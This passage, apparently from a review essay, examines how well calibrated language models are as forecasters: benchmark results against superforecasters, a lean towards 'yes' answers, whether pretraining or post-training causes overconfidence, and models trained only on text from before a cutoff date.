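Claude's forecasts were too extreme at both ends, the same kind of overconfidence as the bold restaurant forecaster's but less severe. The error was larger among the high forecasts, so the average forecast was about four points above the true rate. With 300 questions, an upward error of that size could be due to chance.

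The other four models had ECEs of 0.28 to 0.40. GPT-5.2 had the highest, and Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. But these figures are probably inflated because models misunderstood the prompt, which asked for a yes or no and then for the probability that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions but gave a probability of yes below 50% only once. It had apparently reported its confidence in its own answer, so when it was 95% sure that something would not happen, its answer was scored as a 95% forecast that it would. The other three models seem to have sometimes made the same mistake.

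One can avoid the problem by comparing a model's average confidence, whichever answer it favoured, with the share of its answers that were right.

| | Average confidence | Correct answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points |
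| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points |

All five were still overconfident, but by much less than the ECEs suggest. The three models that Nel describes as reasoning models (the last three in the table) were the most overconfident. But they differ from the other two in many ways, so this doesn't show that reasoning was the cause.

Models forecast better when they can read the news. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, with short summaries of news articles published before each question closed. OpenAI's o3 had the best Brier score, 0.135, followed by GPT-4.1 at 0.154 and GPT-4o at 0.188. Expert forecasters whom Metaculus paid to answer some of the same questions did significantly better. For 130 of the questions, Lu collected the articles on the day the question opened,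 so they could not contain later news. The models did about as well on these as on the rest, which suggests that leaks through the articles were not a large problem.

Lu also tried a prompt that resembles writing in hindsight, asking the models for a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which two famous forecasters talked about the event. o3's Brier score worsened to 0.199 and GPT-4.1's to 0.184, although one Qwen model's score improved slightly. Writing as if the event had already happened may have made the forecasts too certain. But the prompt also described the two forecasters as never wrong, which could have had the same effect.

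In the largest of these tests, Li, Li and Cong (2026, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*) gave six models 3,000 Polymarket questions with no news or other context. About half of the questions had resolved on or after 30 June 2025. On those, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and two older Qwen models scored 0.210 and 0.234. Forecasting the overall rate of yes answers for every question would have scored 0.216. Three of the Claude models had cutoffs after June 2025 and could have known some of the answers, but the best score came from Opus 4.1, whose cutoff was in March 2025.

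Li and colleagues also split the Brier score of a Claude Opus model into three parts, using a standard formula:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answer is yes. The sum is 0.09 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.33 for the bold restaurant forecaster and 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193 for Opus on the later questions.

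A reliability of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, enough to matter to someone acting on a forecast. Yet perfect calibration would have improved the Brier score only from 0.193 to 0.181. Most of the error came from not knowing which events would happen, and a model trained on a perfectly balanced archive would have had that problem too.

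### How models compare with experts

For some years, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were clearly ahead of the models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports results from ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test. The best model in 2025 was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

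This comparison has drawn two objections. Good Judgment, the firm behind the Superforecaster name, points out in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024. The superforecasters and the newest models have answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The second objection concerns questions taken from prediction markets, for which ForecastBench supplies the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters tested by August had done worse than that price and none had reliably beaten it. A system could therefore score well on those questions by copying the price.

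Metaculus runs a contest that avoids both problems. Ten professional forecasters and a large number of automated systems, or bots, answer the same questions in the same few days, and neither group can see the other's forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score for the ten best bots as a team is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}}\right)$$

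*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that bots averaged between −9 and −20 against professional forecasters in the four contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. A score of −20 means that where the professionals gave 50% to what happened, the bots gave about 41%. The spring and summer 2026 results are statistically indistinguishable from a tie, though the four highest-ranked individuals in the summer were still people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in August in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public. De Neufville works with a company that enters one of the bots.

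The best systems of late 2026 are about as accurate as teams of expert forecasters, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. Each combines several models with a supply of news, so their results don't show how well calibrated a single chatbot would be. The results also don't show whether the errors lean in one direction.

### A lean towards "yes"

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured the direction of errors in model forecasts. Three models estimated the probability of yes for 568 yes-or-no questions that resolved on Metaculus between 2019 and 2025.

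| | Directional error | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.118 | 0.115 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet | +0.071 | 0.079 | 0.161 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.140 | 0.149 | 0.182 |

All three models gave "yes" too high a probability on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Each model's ECE was almost the same size as its directional error, which happens when nearly all the bins err in the same direction. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5's errors on Kalshi went in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

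The models in Spiro's study are old, but the newer contest results don't rule out a similar lean. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and the professionals say 30% while the bots say 42%. The bots would then lose about 3 points per question on average. Metaculus put the bots' true score in the spring between −4.9 and +2.4, with 95% confidence, so a lean of 12 percentage points on such questions would be within the margin of error.

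Spiro's main finding is that the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, from which the paper concludes that they work as "a single oracle with noise". But much of this correlation arises because an error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If two people picked every forecast independently at random between 0 and 100%, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75 even though they shared no information or bias. This is because both errors would be negative or zero when an event happened, and positive or zero when it didn't.

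For comparison, Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A fair comparison would need people's errors on the same 568 questions, calculated in the same way. In the Polymarket study by Li and colleagues, the correlation between different models' squared errors was 0.42 on earlier questions and 0.62 on later ones. They attribute the increase to models giving similar cautious forecasts when they can't recall the answer. Squared errors also depend on the shared outcome, so some of the correlation in these figures is automatic too.

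Many of Spiro's questions resolved before the models' training cutoffs. To check for leaks, Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three models were both correct and at least 95% certain. Removing only correct answers makes the models look worse, and it leaves in the questions they half remembered. Spiro argues that leaked answers pull forecasts towards the truth, so the measured bias is too small. Accurate memories do have this effect, but vague ones may not. In Fezzi's study of cancer trials, for example, models wrongly recalled many completed trials as having stopped early.

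### Did the models inherit the bias from people?

Spiro also tested whether the models' overestimates came from human writing. If they did, models and people should overestimate the likelihood of the same kinds of events. Spiro sorted the questions into five subjects and compared the models' average errors with those of the Metaculus crowd, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

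| | Models' error | Crowd's error before ChatGPT (questions) | Crowd's error after (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | +0.079 | +0.001 (20) | +0.017 (11) |
| Geopolitics | +0.074 | +0.068 (90) | −0.065 (19) |
| Health | +0.121 | −0.016 (34) | +0.168 (6) |
| Society | +0.167 | +0.133 (31) | +0.027 (15) |
| Technology | +0.249 | +0.250 (16) | −0.081 (8) |

The correlation between the models' errors and the crowd's was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 after it. Spiro takes the first figure as a sign that the models inherited their biases from people, but the evidence for this is weak. With only five subjects, the correlation falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.053). It also drops to about 0.55 without the 16 questions about technology.

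Shared outcomes could also distort this comparison. If unusually few of those 16 technologies arrived on time by chance, both the crowd and the models would appear to have overestimated technology, even if neither had a lasting bias. Most of the questions behind the models' errors date from before ChatGPT, so such luck would affect the models' figures and the crowd's earlier figures together. It would do much less to align the models' figures with the crowd's later ones, which come from different questions. Luck could therefore help explain both the high correlation with the earlier figures and its disappearance with the later ones.

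A better test would use hundreds of new questions on many subjects. It would also compare the models' errors on half the questions with the crowd's errors on the other half, so that luck with a particular outcome couldn't affect both.

### Three explanations for the lean

The lean towards "yes" has at least three possible causes, and only the first involves biased records. Models' training data may contain too many accounts of success. Models may also tend to agree with the wording of a question, regardless of its content. Or they may lack information and give probabilities close to 50% on questions where the answer is usually no.

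The last cause is hedging towards 50%, which raises the average forecast when most questions resolve to no, even without a bias towards success or the word "yes". According to Metaculus, 67% of the yes-or-no questions in its spring contest resolved to no, and about 70% do on its main site. If 30% of events happen and a model moves each well-calibrated forecast halfway to 50%, its average forecast is 40%. That is a directional error of +0.10, in the middle of the range that Spiro found. The Metaculus crowd was much better calibrated on Spiro's questions, but it had access to the news, while the models had only the question and a short background text.

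Researchers could separate the three causes by asking about both successes and failures, and about both rare and common events, always phrasing the question as whether the event will happen.

| Cause | Rare success | Common success | Rare failure | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text with too many successes | too high | too high | too low | too low |
| Agreement with the question | too high | too high | too high | too high |
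| Staying close to 50% | too high | too low | too high | too low |

No published study seems to have filled in the whole table for one set of models, but some existing results fit parts of it. Completing a cancer trial is a common success, and all four of Fezzi's models gave it too low a probability on average. Only a tendency to forecast close to 50% predicts this, although the models' memorization of the trials complicates the result. But Claude's forecasts on Kalshi were too far from 50%, so that tendency doesn't explain them.

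Another test is to ask each question in two opposite forms, which can help separate a model's tendency to agree from bias in what it has read. The probabilities for "Will the minister leave office by June?" and "Will the minister still be in office in June?" should add up to 100%. If the true chance of leaving is 30%, a model that tends to agree might give 40% and 80%, for a total of 120%. A model that has read too many reports of resignations, and too few of ministers staying on, might give 40% and 60%, which add up to 100% but are both wrong. Cho and Koshiyama's paired questions about success and failure use the same idea.

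If biased records are the cause, the error in forecasts of success should also vary with the reporting ratio. Forecasts should be too high where writers ignore failures and too low where failures make the news. The comparison suggested earlier for branches of medicine with similar true success rates would work for other subjects too.

### People also overestimate success

Human crowds' forecasts are usually well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some important areas. Forecasts about people's personal goals are another exception.

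In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,150 markets on the play-money betting site Manifold, each about the future of the person who opened it. Typical questions were whether the person would go to the gym three times that week or finish a thesis draft by Friday. The final prices implied that 49.4% of these markets would resolve to yes, but only 45.0% did. When the price was between 20% and 80%, the overestimate was 9.4 percentage points. In markets about outside events, the overall error was only 0.9 points.

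Other traders caused much of this error. Nearly all the markets opened at 50%. On the first day, traders lowered the price of outside events by an average of 4.5 points, towards how often such events happen. They lowered the price of people's goals by only 0.8 points, although fewer than half of those goals succeeded. The overestimate was even larger in markets where the person with the goal never traded, so it didn't depend on people betting on themselves.

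The study also provides some evidence on whether people lean towards success or towards "yes". In 294 of the markets, "yes" meant something the person presumably didn't want, such as relapsing or falling ill. The final prices of these markets averaged 27.7%, and 27.2% resolved to yes. A general lean towards "yes" would have made those prices too high as well. The result is tentative because a keyword search found only about half of such markets, and the difference from the other markets was not statistically significant after Chen and colleagues corrected for multiple tests.

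People with an incentive to be accurate can evidently look up how often similar goals succeed and still overestimate a particular person's chances. If they write about goals with the same optimism, models could learn that optimism even from text that records every failure. The study did not test language models, but its questions would suit such a test well because they include both wanted and unwanted outcomes.

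### Picking successful founders

Language models seem likely to be too optimistic about start-ups, since people write far more about the few that become huge than about the many that close. In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 9,000 anonymous profiles of American founders and asked which would succeed. A founder counted as successful if their company was sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or raised more than that from investors. In the dataset, 9% of founders succeeded, compared with about 1.9% of comparable founders in reality.

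The paper reports each model's precision and recall. Precision is the share of the founders it labelled successful who did succeed, and recall is the share of all successful founders that it found. Together they show how many founders each model labelled successful:

$$\text{share labelled successful} = 9\% \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

For GPT-4o, this is 9% × 16.2 / 29.1, or about 5%.

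| | Precision | Recall | Labelled successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.9% | 48.6% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.5% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6% | 8.4% | 2.0% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

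Three models labelled far more than 9% of the founders successful, three labelled between 1.9% (the real rate) and 9%, and three labelled less than 1.9%. Every model's precision was above 9%, so all of them could tell stronger founders from weaker ones to some extent.

However, a low share of positive labels doesn't show pessimism, because yes-or-no labels don't record probabilities. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave every founder a 9% chance of success would label none of them successful, since each is more likely to fail. GPT-5's 0.7% could therefore come from accurate probabilities or from ones that are too low.

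The high shares are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 49.4% of founders successful. If it used the label only for founders it gave at least a 50% chance, its average forecast would be at least 25%, which is at least 16 points too high. By the same reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average forecast would be at least 15% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's at least 13%. But a model may have used "successful" to mean "more promising than most", in which case its probabilities can't be inferred from the labels. Asking the models for a percentage for each founder would show whether they were too optimistic.

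The share of founders labelled successful ranged from 0.5% to 49% across the nine models. All nine were probably trained on much of the same admiring coverage of famous founders, so the slant of that coverage can't explain such a large difference. Some of the difference must come from how each developer trained its model, or from how each model interpreted the question.

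## Pretraining or later training: where directional error arises

Later training could explain why the nine models disagreed so widely about founders. Testing the same model before and after post-training would help check this. A directional error caused by biased text should already be present in the base model, whereas one caused by post-training should appear or change afterwards.

Neither result is conclusive on its own. An error in the base model can have causes other than its training text, and an error learned from that text may not appear until post-training teaches the model to answer questions.

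### Paired questions about success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama ran this comparison with 60 invented scenarios about studying, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and projects at work. Each scenario has one question about success and another about failure, and the model answers them separately with a number from 0 to 100. The score, which they call Skew, is

$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) - \bigl(100 - P(\text{failure})\bigr)$$

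In one scenario, a student who has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar is about to take a final exam. GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 20% chance of not passing. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so the Skew is 72 − 80 = −8. Cho and Koshiyama call a negative score pessimistic and a positive one optimistic. GPT-5.4 averaged +10.0 over all 60 scenarios, so this answer was unusual for it.

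Fourteen of the 16 models tested had positive average offsets, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had negative ones. The average offset was zero on 15 control questions that gave the base rate or involved simple chance events such as rolling a die.

"Optimistic" may be the wrong label for a positive score. The formula equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so a model can score as optimistic by giving failure too high a probability. Cho and Koshiyama report the average success and failure answers separately for six models, from a smaller set of runs. The last column of the table averages the success answer with 100 minus the failure answer, which cancels any general tendency to give high or low numbers.

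| | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Chance of success from both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

Haiku counts as optimistic and Sonnet as pessimistic, although both models' answers imply the same 47% chance of success, which makes failure more likely than success. The student and the exam are hypothetical, so there is no way to tell whether 47% is too high or too low.

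Skew therefore mostly measures whether a model gives high numbers to whatever the question asks about. That makes it useful for studying agreement with the question, one of the possible reasons for the lean towards "yes" on Metaculus. Like the pair of questions about the minister, it can't detect a belief that is consistent but wrong, such as the belief that things usually turn out well.

### Eleven models before and after post-training

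Cho and Koshiyama also put the 60 pairs of questions to eleven base models and their chat versions. The two versions of each model have the same architecture and pretraining, so most of the difference between them should come from post-training.

| | Base model | Chat version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
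| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

The base models' scores ranged from about −34 to +16. Six were positive, five were negative, and the average was −1.5. Post-training lowered every Qwen model's score and raised every Llama model's score.

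The base models do not all have positive Skew scores, as they should if written text gave every model the same optimism and Skew could detect it. Post-training also raised the scores in some model families and lowered them in others. When 17 models answered in six languages, the typical spread in Skew was 7.2 points between models in the same language, but only 1.5 points between languages for the same model. The slant of writing in a particular language therefore seems to matter little, although what a model learns from text in one language may also affect its answers in others.

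Models from one developer probably share much of their post-training, so the agreement within the Qwen and Llama families is closer to two separate observations than to nine. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's training rewarded truthfulness more and Llama's rewarded helpfulness more, but they haven't tested this.

The results also don't rule out a contribution from pretraining. Within each family, the models that scored higher before post-training tended to score higher afterwards. The correlation between base and chat scores is 0.93 for the five Qwen pairs and 0.83 for the four Llama pairs. These figures are imprecise because there are so few pairs, but they suggest that post-training shifted the scores of a whole family without removing the differences between its base models.

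The base scores are also less reliable than the chat scores. Only 11% of the Mistral base model's answers were in the required format, compared with about 60% for the two larger Llama base models. Even a correctly formatted number may have little to do with the question. A model that wrote 33 for every scenario would have a Skew of −34, about the same as the smallest Llama base model's. The smallest models' scores may therefore have changed so much because post-training taught them to answer the question at all.

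### Swapping the training examples

Another way to separate the two stages is to give different base models the same later training, as Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky did in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). They trained two older base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two collections of instructions with example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated the training three times for each combination of model and collection, with different random settings, and measured 32 cognitive biases. Thirty of the tests, including those for hindsight and survivorship bias, came from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues described earlier.

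Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared a collection of examples. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, and is higher when the members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. It was 0.10 for models grouped by base, 0.03 for models grouped by examples and 0.01 for random groups. A score of 0.10 is still weak, but the result also held for six models that other teams had built from Llama 2 and Mistral.

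The averages for the three most relevant biases were:

| | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight bias | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Survivorship bias | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Optimism bias | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Hindsight bias seems to depend on the base model. But the three T5 models trained on Flan scored 0.00, 0.35 and 0.38, so chance could account for much of the difference between T5 and OLMo. The other two biases were too close to zero to trace to either pretraining or later training.

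Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases originate mainly in pretraining. Their result doesn't show that the text causes them, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. Testing the effect of the text would require training one architecture on two different archives, which the researchers considered too expensive.

Their conclusion conflicts less with the Qwen and Llama results than it seems to, because the models they studied learned only by imitating example answers, whereas developers usually go on to train chat models on preferences or rewards. Imitation may preserve most of a base model's habits, while the later steps change some of them considerably. The effects of post-training also varied in the study of null hypotheses, where proposals of null hypotheses became much rarer in two models but not in a third.

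### Confidence before and after post-training

The evidence on overconfidence is more consistent. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. To separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, the researchers also gave the post-trained models the plain prompt that they used for the base models. The averages for the six models, with confidence read from the answer tokens, were:

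| | Correct answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Post-training made the models slightly more accurate but much worse calibrated. Most of the damage was there even without the chat format.

The base models' advantage also extends to questions without answer options. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, had post-trained models answer trivia questions and measured the probability that each model's base version gave to the same answers. Both versions scored the same answers, so answer quality can't explain the difference in calibration. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE was 0.17 with the post-trained model's probabilities and 0.03 with the base model's. It fell from 0.21 to 0.03 for OLMo 2 7B, and from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B. Base models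 aren't well calibrated on everything, though. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, their probabilities had ECEs of 0.23 to 0.32.

It is less clear which step of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the model after training on demonstrations, and the model after further training on preferences. In the last step, it learned to favour whichever of two answers a judge had preferred. The preference-trained version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Their theory predicts this, because training on demonstrations uses the same loss as pretraining and training on preferences does not.

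But Tan and colleagues found some damage to calibration after every post-training method they examined in OLMo 2. This is consistent with the theory too, because it predicts calibration only on text like the training text, and demonstrations may differ from the test questions. The two teams also measured confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues used the share of 50 answers that agreed, while Tan and colleagues averaged the token probabilities of a single answer.

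Calibration is also much worse when models write their confidence as a percentage, which is how many forecasting tests obtain probabilities. In the MMLU study, the researchers showed each model all four options in turn and asked how confident it was that each was correct. The average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models in chat format. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that gave every option 64% would have an ECE of 0.39. Stated confidence was already poorly calibrated in the base models, and post-training made it worse. The base models may have learned from text that people usually attach high percentages to the claims they write down, or they may have failed to follow the instructions.

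Post-trained models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own. The researchers placed the same answer, word for word, in either the model's turn or the user's and asked how likely it was to be correct. On average, confidence in the model's "own" answer was 16 points higher when they measured it from token probabilities, 18 points higher when they asked for a percentage and 27 points higher when they asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high".

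### Why rewards can produce overconfidence

Training on rewards can make a model overconfident even if every reward is accurate. Suppose the evidence gives one answer a 60% chance of being correct and another 40%. Pretraining loss is lowest when the model assigns the answers those same probabilities. In reward training, the model might earn 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it keeps choosing the answers in the same proportions, it earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average. If it always chooses the first answer, it earns 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 100%, although the evidence has not changed. Developers usually limit how far the model can move from its starting point, which weakens the effect.

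Human raters who dislike answers that express doubt could add to the problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer the raters prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a public reward model with questions about capital cities. The researchers gave the model only the opening of each reply, such as "I think it's", so the correctness of the answer could not affect the score. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86.

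Newer reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one from the 2024 study, on answers that began with either "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" or "The answer is". A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it expresses doubt, but all five gave the direct version a significantly higher score. Adding doubt to the correct answer also reduced their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one, by 22.6% on average.

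The human judgements behind these models show a much smaller difference. In the preference data the 2024 study examined, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%). The researchers conclude that people dislike doubt but don't favour certainty.

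Another explanation is that answers expressing doubt are more often wrong. Elsewhere in *Relying on the Unreliable*, language models answered multiple-choice questions correctly 32% of the time when they expressed doubt and 53% of the time when they expressed certainty. If the preference data have a similar pattern, people who cared only about correctness would also reject more of the answers that express doubt. A reward model could then learn to penalise expressions of doubt even when the answer is right.

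The same study found that expressions of doubt were more common than expressions of certainty in base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, and in a GPT-3 version trained on demonstrations. Certainty was more common in the versions trained with human feedback. If confident retrospective writing had made models sound sure, the base models should have sounded sure too. This suggests that the confident tone came from preference training, though these models are old and their wording may not match their probabilities.

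Removing expressions of doubt also makes a model seem certain to its users. When 25 people saw the openings of replies to hard trivia questions, they chose to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty.

### Overconfidence without optimism

Sounding sure is different from expecting success. Training that discourages doubt might push forecasts toward 0% or 100% without changing their average, as with the bold restaurant forecaster. It could produce a directional error only if most of the original forecasts were on the same side of 50%.

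There is therefore good evidence that post-training causes overconfidence on factual questions, at least when researchers measure confidence from the models' probabilities. Some of the overconfidence in stated percentages is present before post-training, and its origin is unknown. The evidence that either stage causes optimism is much weaker. Post-training clearly changes how readily a model gives high numbers, but none of these experiments measured whether base models expect too many real-world successes.

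Models such as OLMo 2 make that test possible because their developers publish a copy after each stage of post-training. Researchers could ask every copy the earlier paired questions about successes and failures, using real events from after the training cutoff. If the base model's forecasts of success were already too high, the training text would be a plausible cause, though confirming this would require training a model on changed text.

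## Changing the training text, the prompt or the output

Correcting a model's errors can also help show what caused them. If a model's forecasts of success stop being too high after it trains on more records of failure, the lack of such records probably caused the error. Other corrections reveal less because they can work whatever the cause. For example, subtracting 10 percentage points from every forecast removes a 10-point upward bias regardless of its source.

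Researchers have changed training text by date and by outcome. Most of them wanted to prevent leaks or improve accuracy, and few measured calibration.

### Training only on text from before a date

In the tests of simulated ignorance, telling a model to ignore later events closed only about half of the gap, so some researchers leave later text out of training. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a series of time-bounded models called ChronoGPT. They trained the first, for 1999, on 7 billion tokens of text published before 2000, going through it about three times. They then continued training on newer text and saved a copy of the model for each year through 2024.

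Post-training can reintroduce knowledge from after a model's cutoff date, because modern example conversations mention modern things. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to screen the examples for the chat versions. They kept about 425,000 that it classified, with the highest possible confidence, as needing no knowledge from after 1999.

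To check for leaks, the researchers gave each of the 26 models three consecutive US presidents and asked for the next one. The models were right in 67 of 83 cases from before their cutoffs and in none of the 73 from after. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass, because any model that repeats the last president it knows will look free of leaks. The 2005 model, for example, answered "George W." for every election from 2000 to 2024.

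Leaving out so much text also makes the models weaker. In a trading test based on news headlines, ChronoGPT achieved a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.95, compared with 1.76 for an ordinary model. Leaks could explain some of the difference, as could the ordinary model's better grasp of the news, since it had trained on far more text.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used much older text. Their TypewriterLM has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it in books from Harvard's library. Each answer in its post-training examples uses only words from a passage written before the cutoff, plus a short list of function words such as "the".

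They tested the cutoff by measuring how much 2,344 historical events surprised the model. They showed it a one-line description of each event with its year and calculated

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description and year})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

so a description that the model finds unlikely gets a high score. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones. The scores of a modern Llama model stayed comparatively flat across the decades and even fell slightly for recent ones.

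New words could account for part of the rise, because a model trained only on text up to 1913 would give "internet" a low probability in any sentence. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) measured this effect in models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. In the largest model, surprisal was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for words from after 1918 than for period words in matched sentences. Modern Polish models showed no such gap. The surprise test is therefore good evidence that a model wasn't trained on later text, but it doesn't measure how unpredictable the events were.

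Text written after the cutoff date is hard to keep out. TypewriterLM could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. Its later volumes had passed the filter because they were listed under the date of the first. A later date in a document also doesn't prove that the document was written later. Kocur found "1989" in an old encyclopedia where the scanning software had misread 1289, and a mention of 1968 in a document about a loan from 1908. After filtering, later text still made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the Polish collection.

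### What a date limit leaves in

A 1913 cutoff keeps the outcome of the First World War out of the training text, but not that of the Crimean War. A historian writing about the Crimean War in 1880 knew who had won and could make the result look inevitable, just as a modern historian could. The cutoff doesn't remove survivorship bias either. A company that prospered for fifty years was more likely to publish a history of itself than one that failed in its second year, and a book had to be published, kept by a library and scanned before TypewriterLM could learn from it. In *Chronologic*, a test of how well models represent the past, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also warn that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour.

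Time-bounded models can still help to separate possible causes of overconfidence. If such a model is overconfident about events after its cutoff, the cause can't be training text that reports how they ended. The slant of the older text could be a cause, as could the model's small size and limited training. The ChronoGPT and TypewriterLM projects tested knowledge, language skills and stock prediction, but not whether the models predict too many successes.

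To remove hindsight as well, researchers would have to select text by how soon after the events it was written. They could keep a newspaper's report on the opening of a railway and drop the anniversary article written after the railway had become profitable. They could then train one model on each kind of article, with the same cutoff and the same number of words, to test whether retrospective writing makes forecasts more extreme.

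### Old posts about future hits

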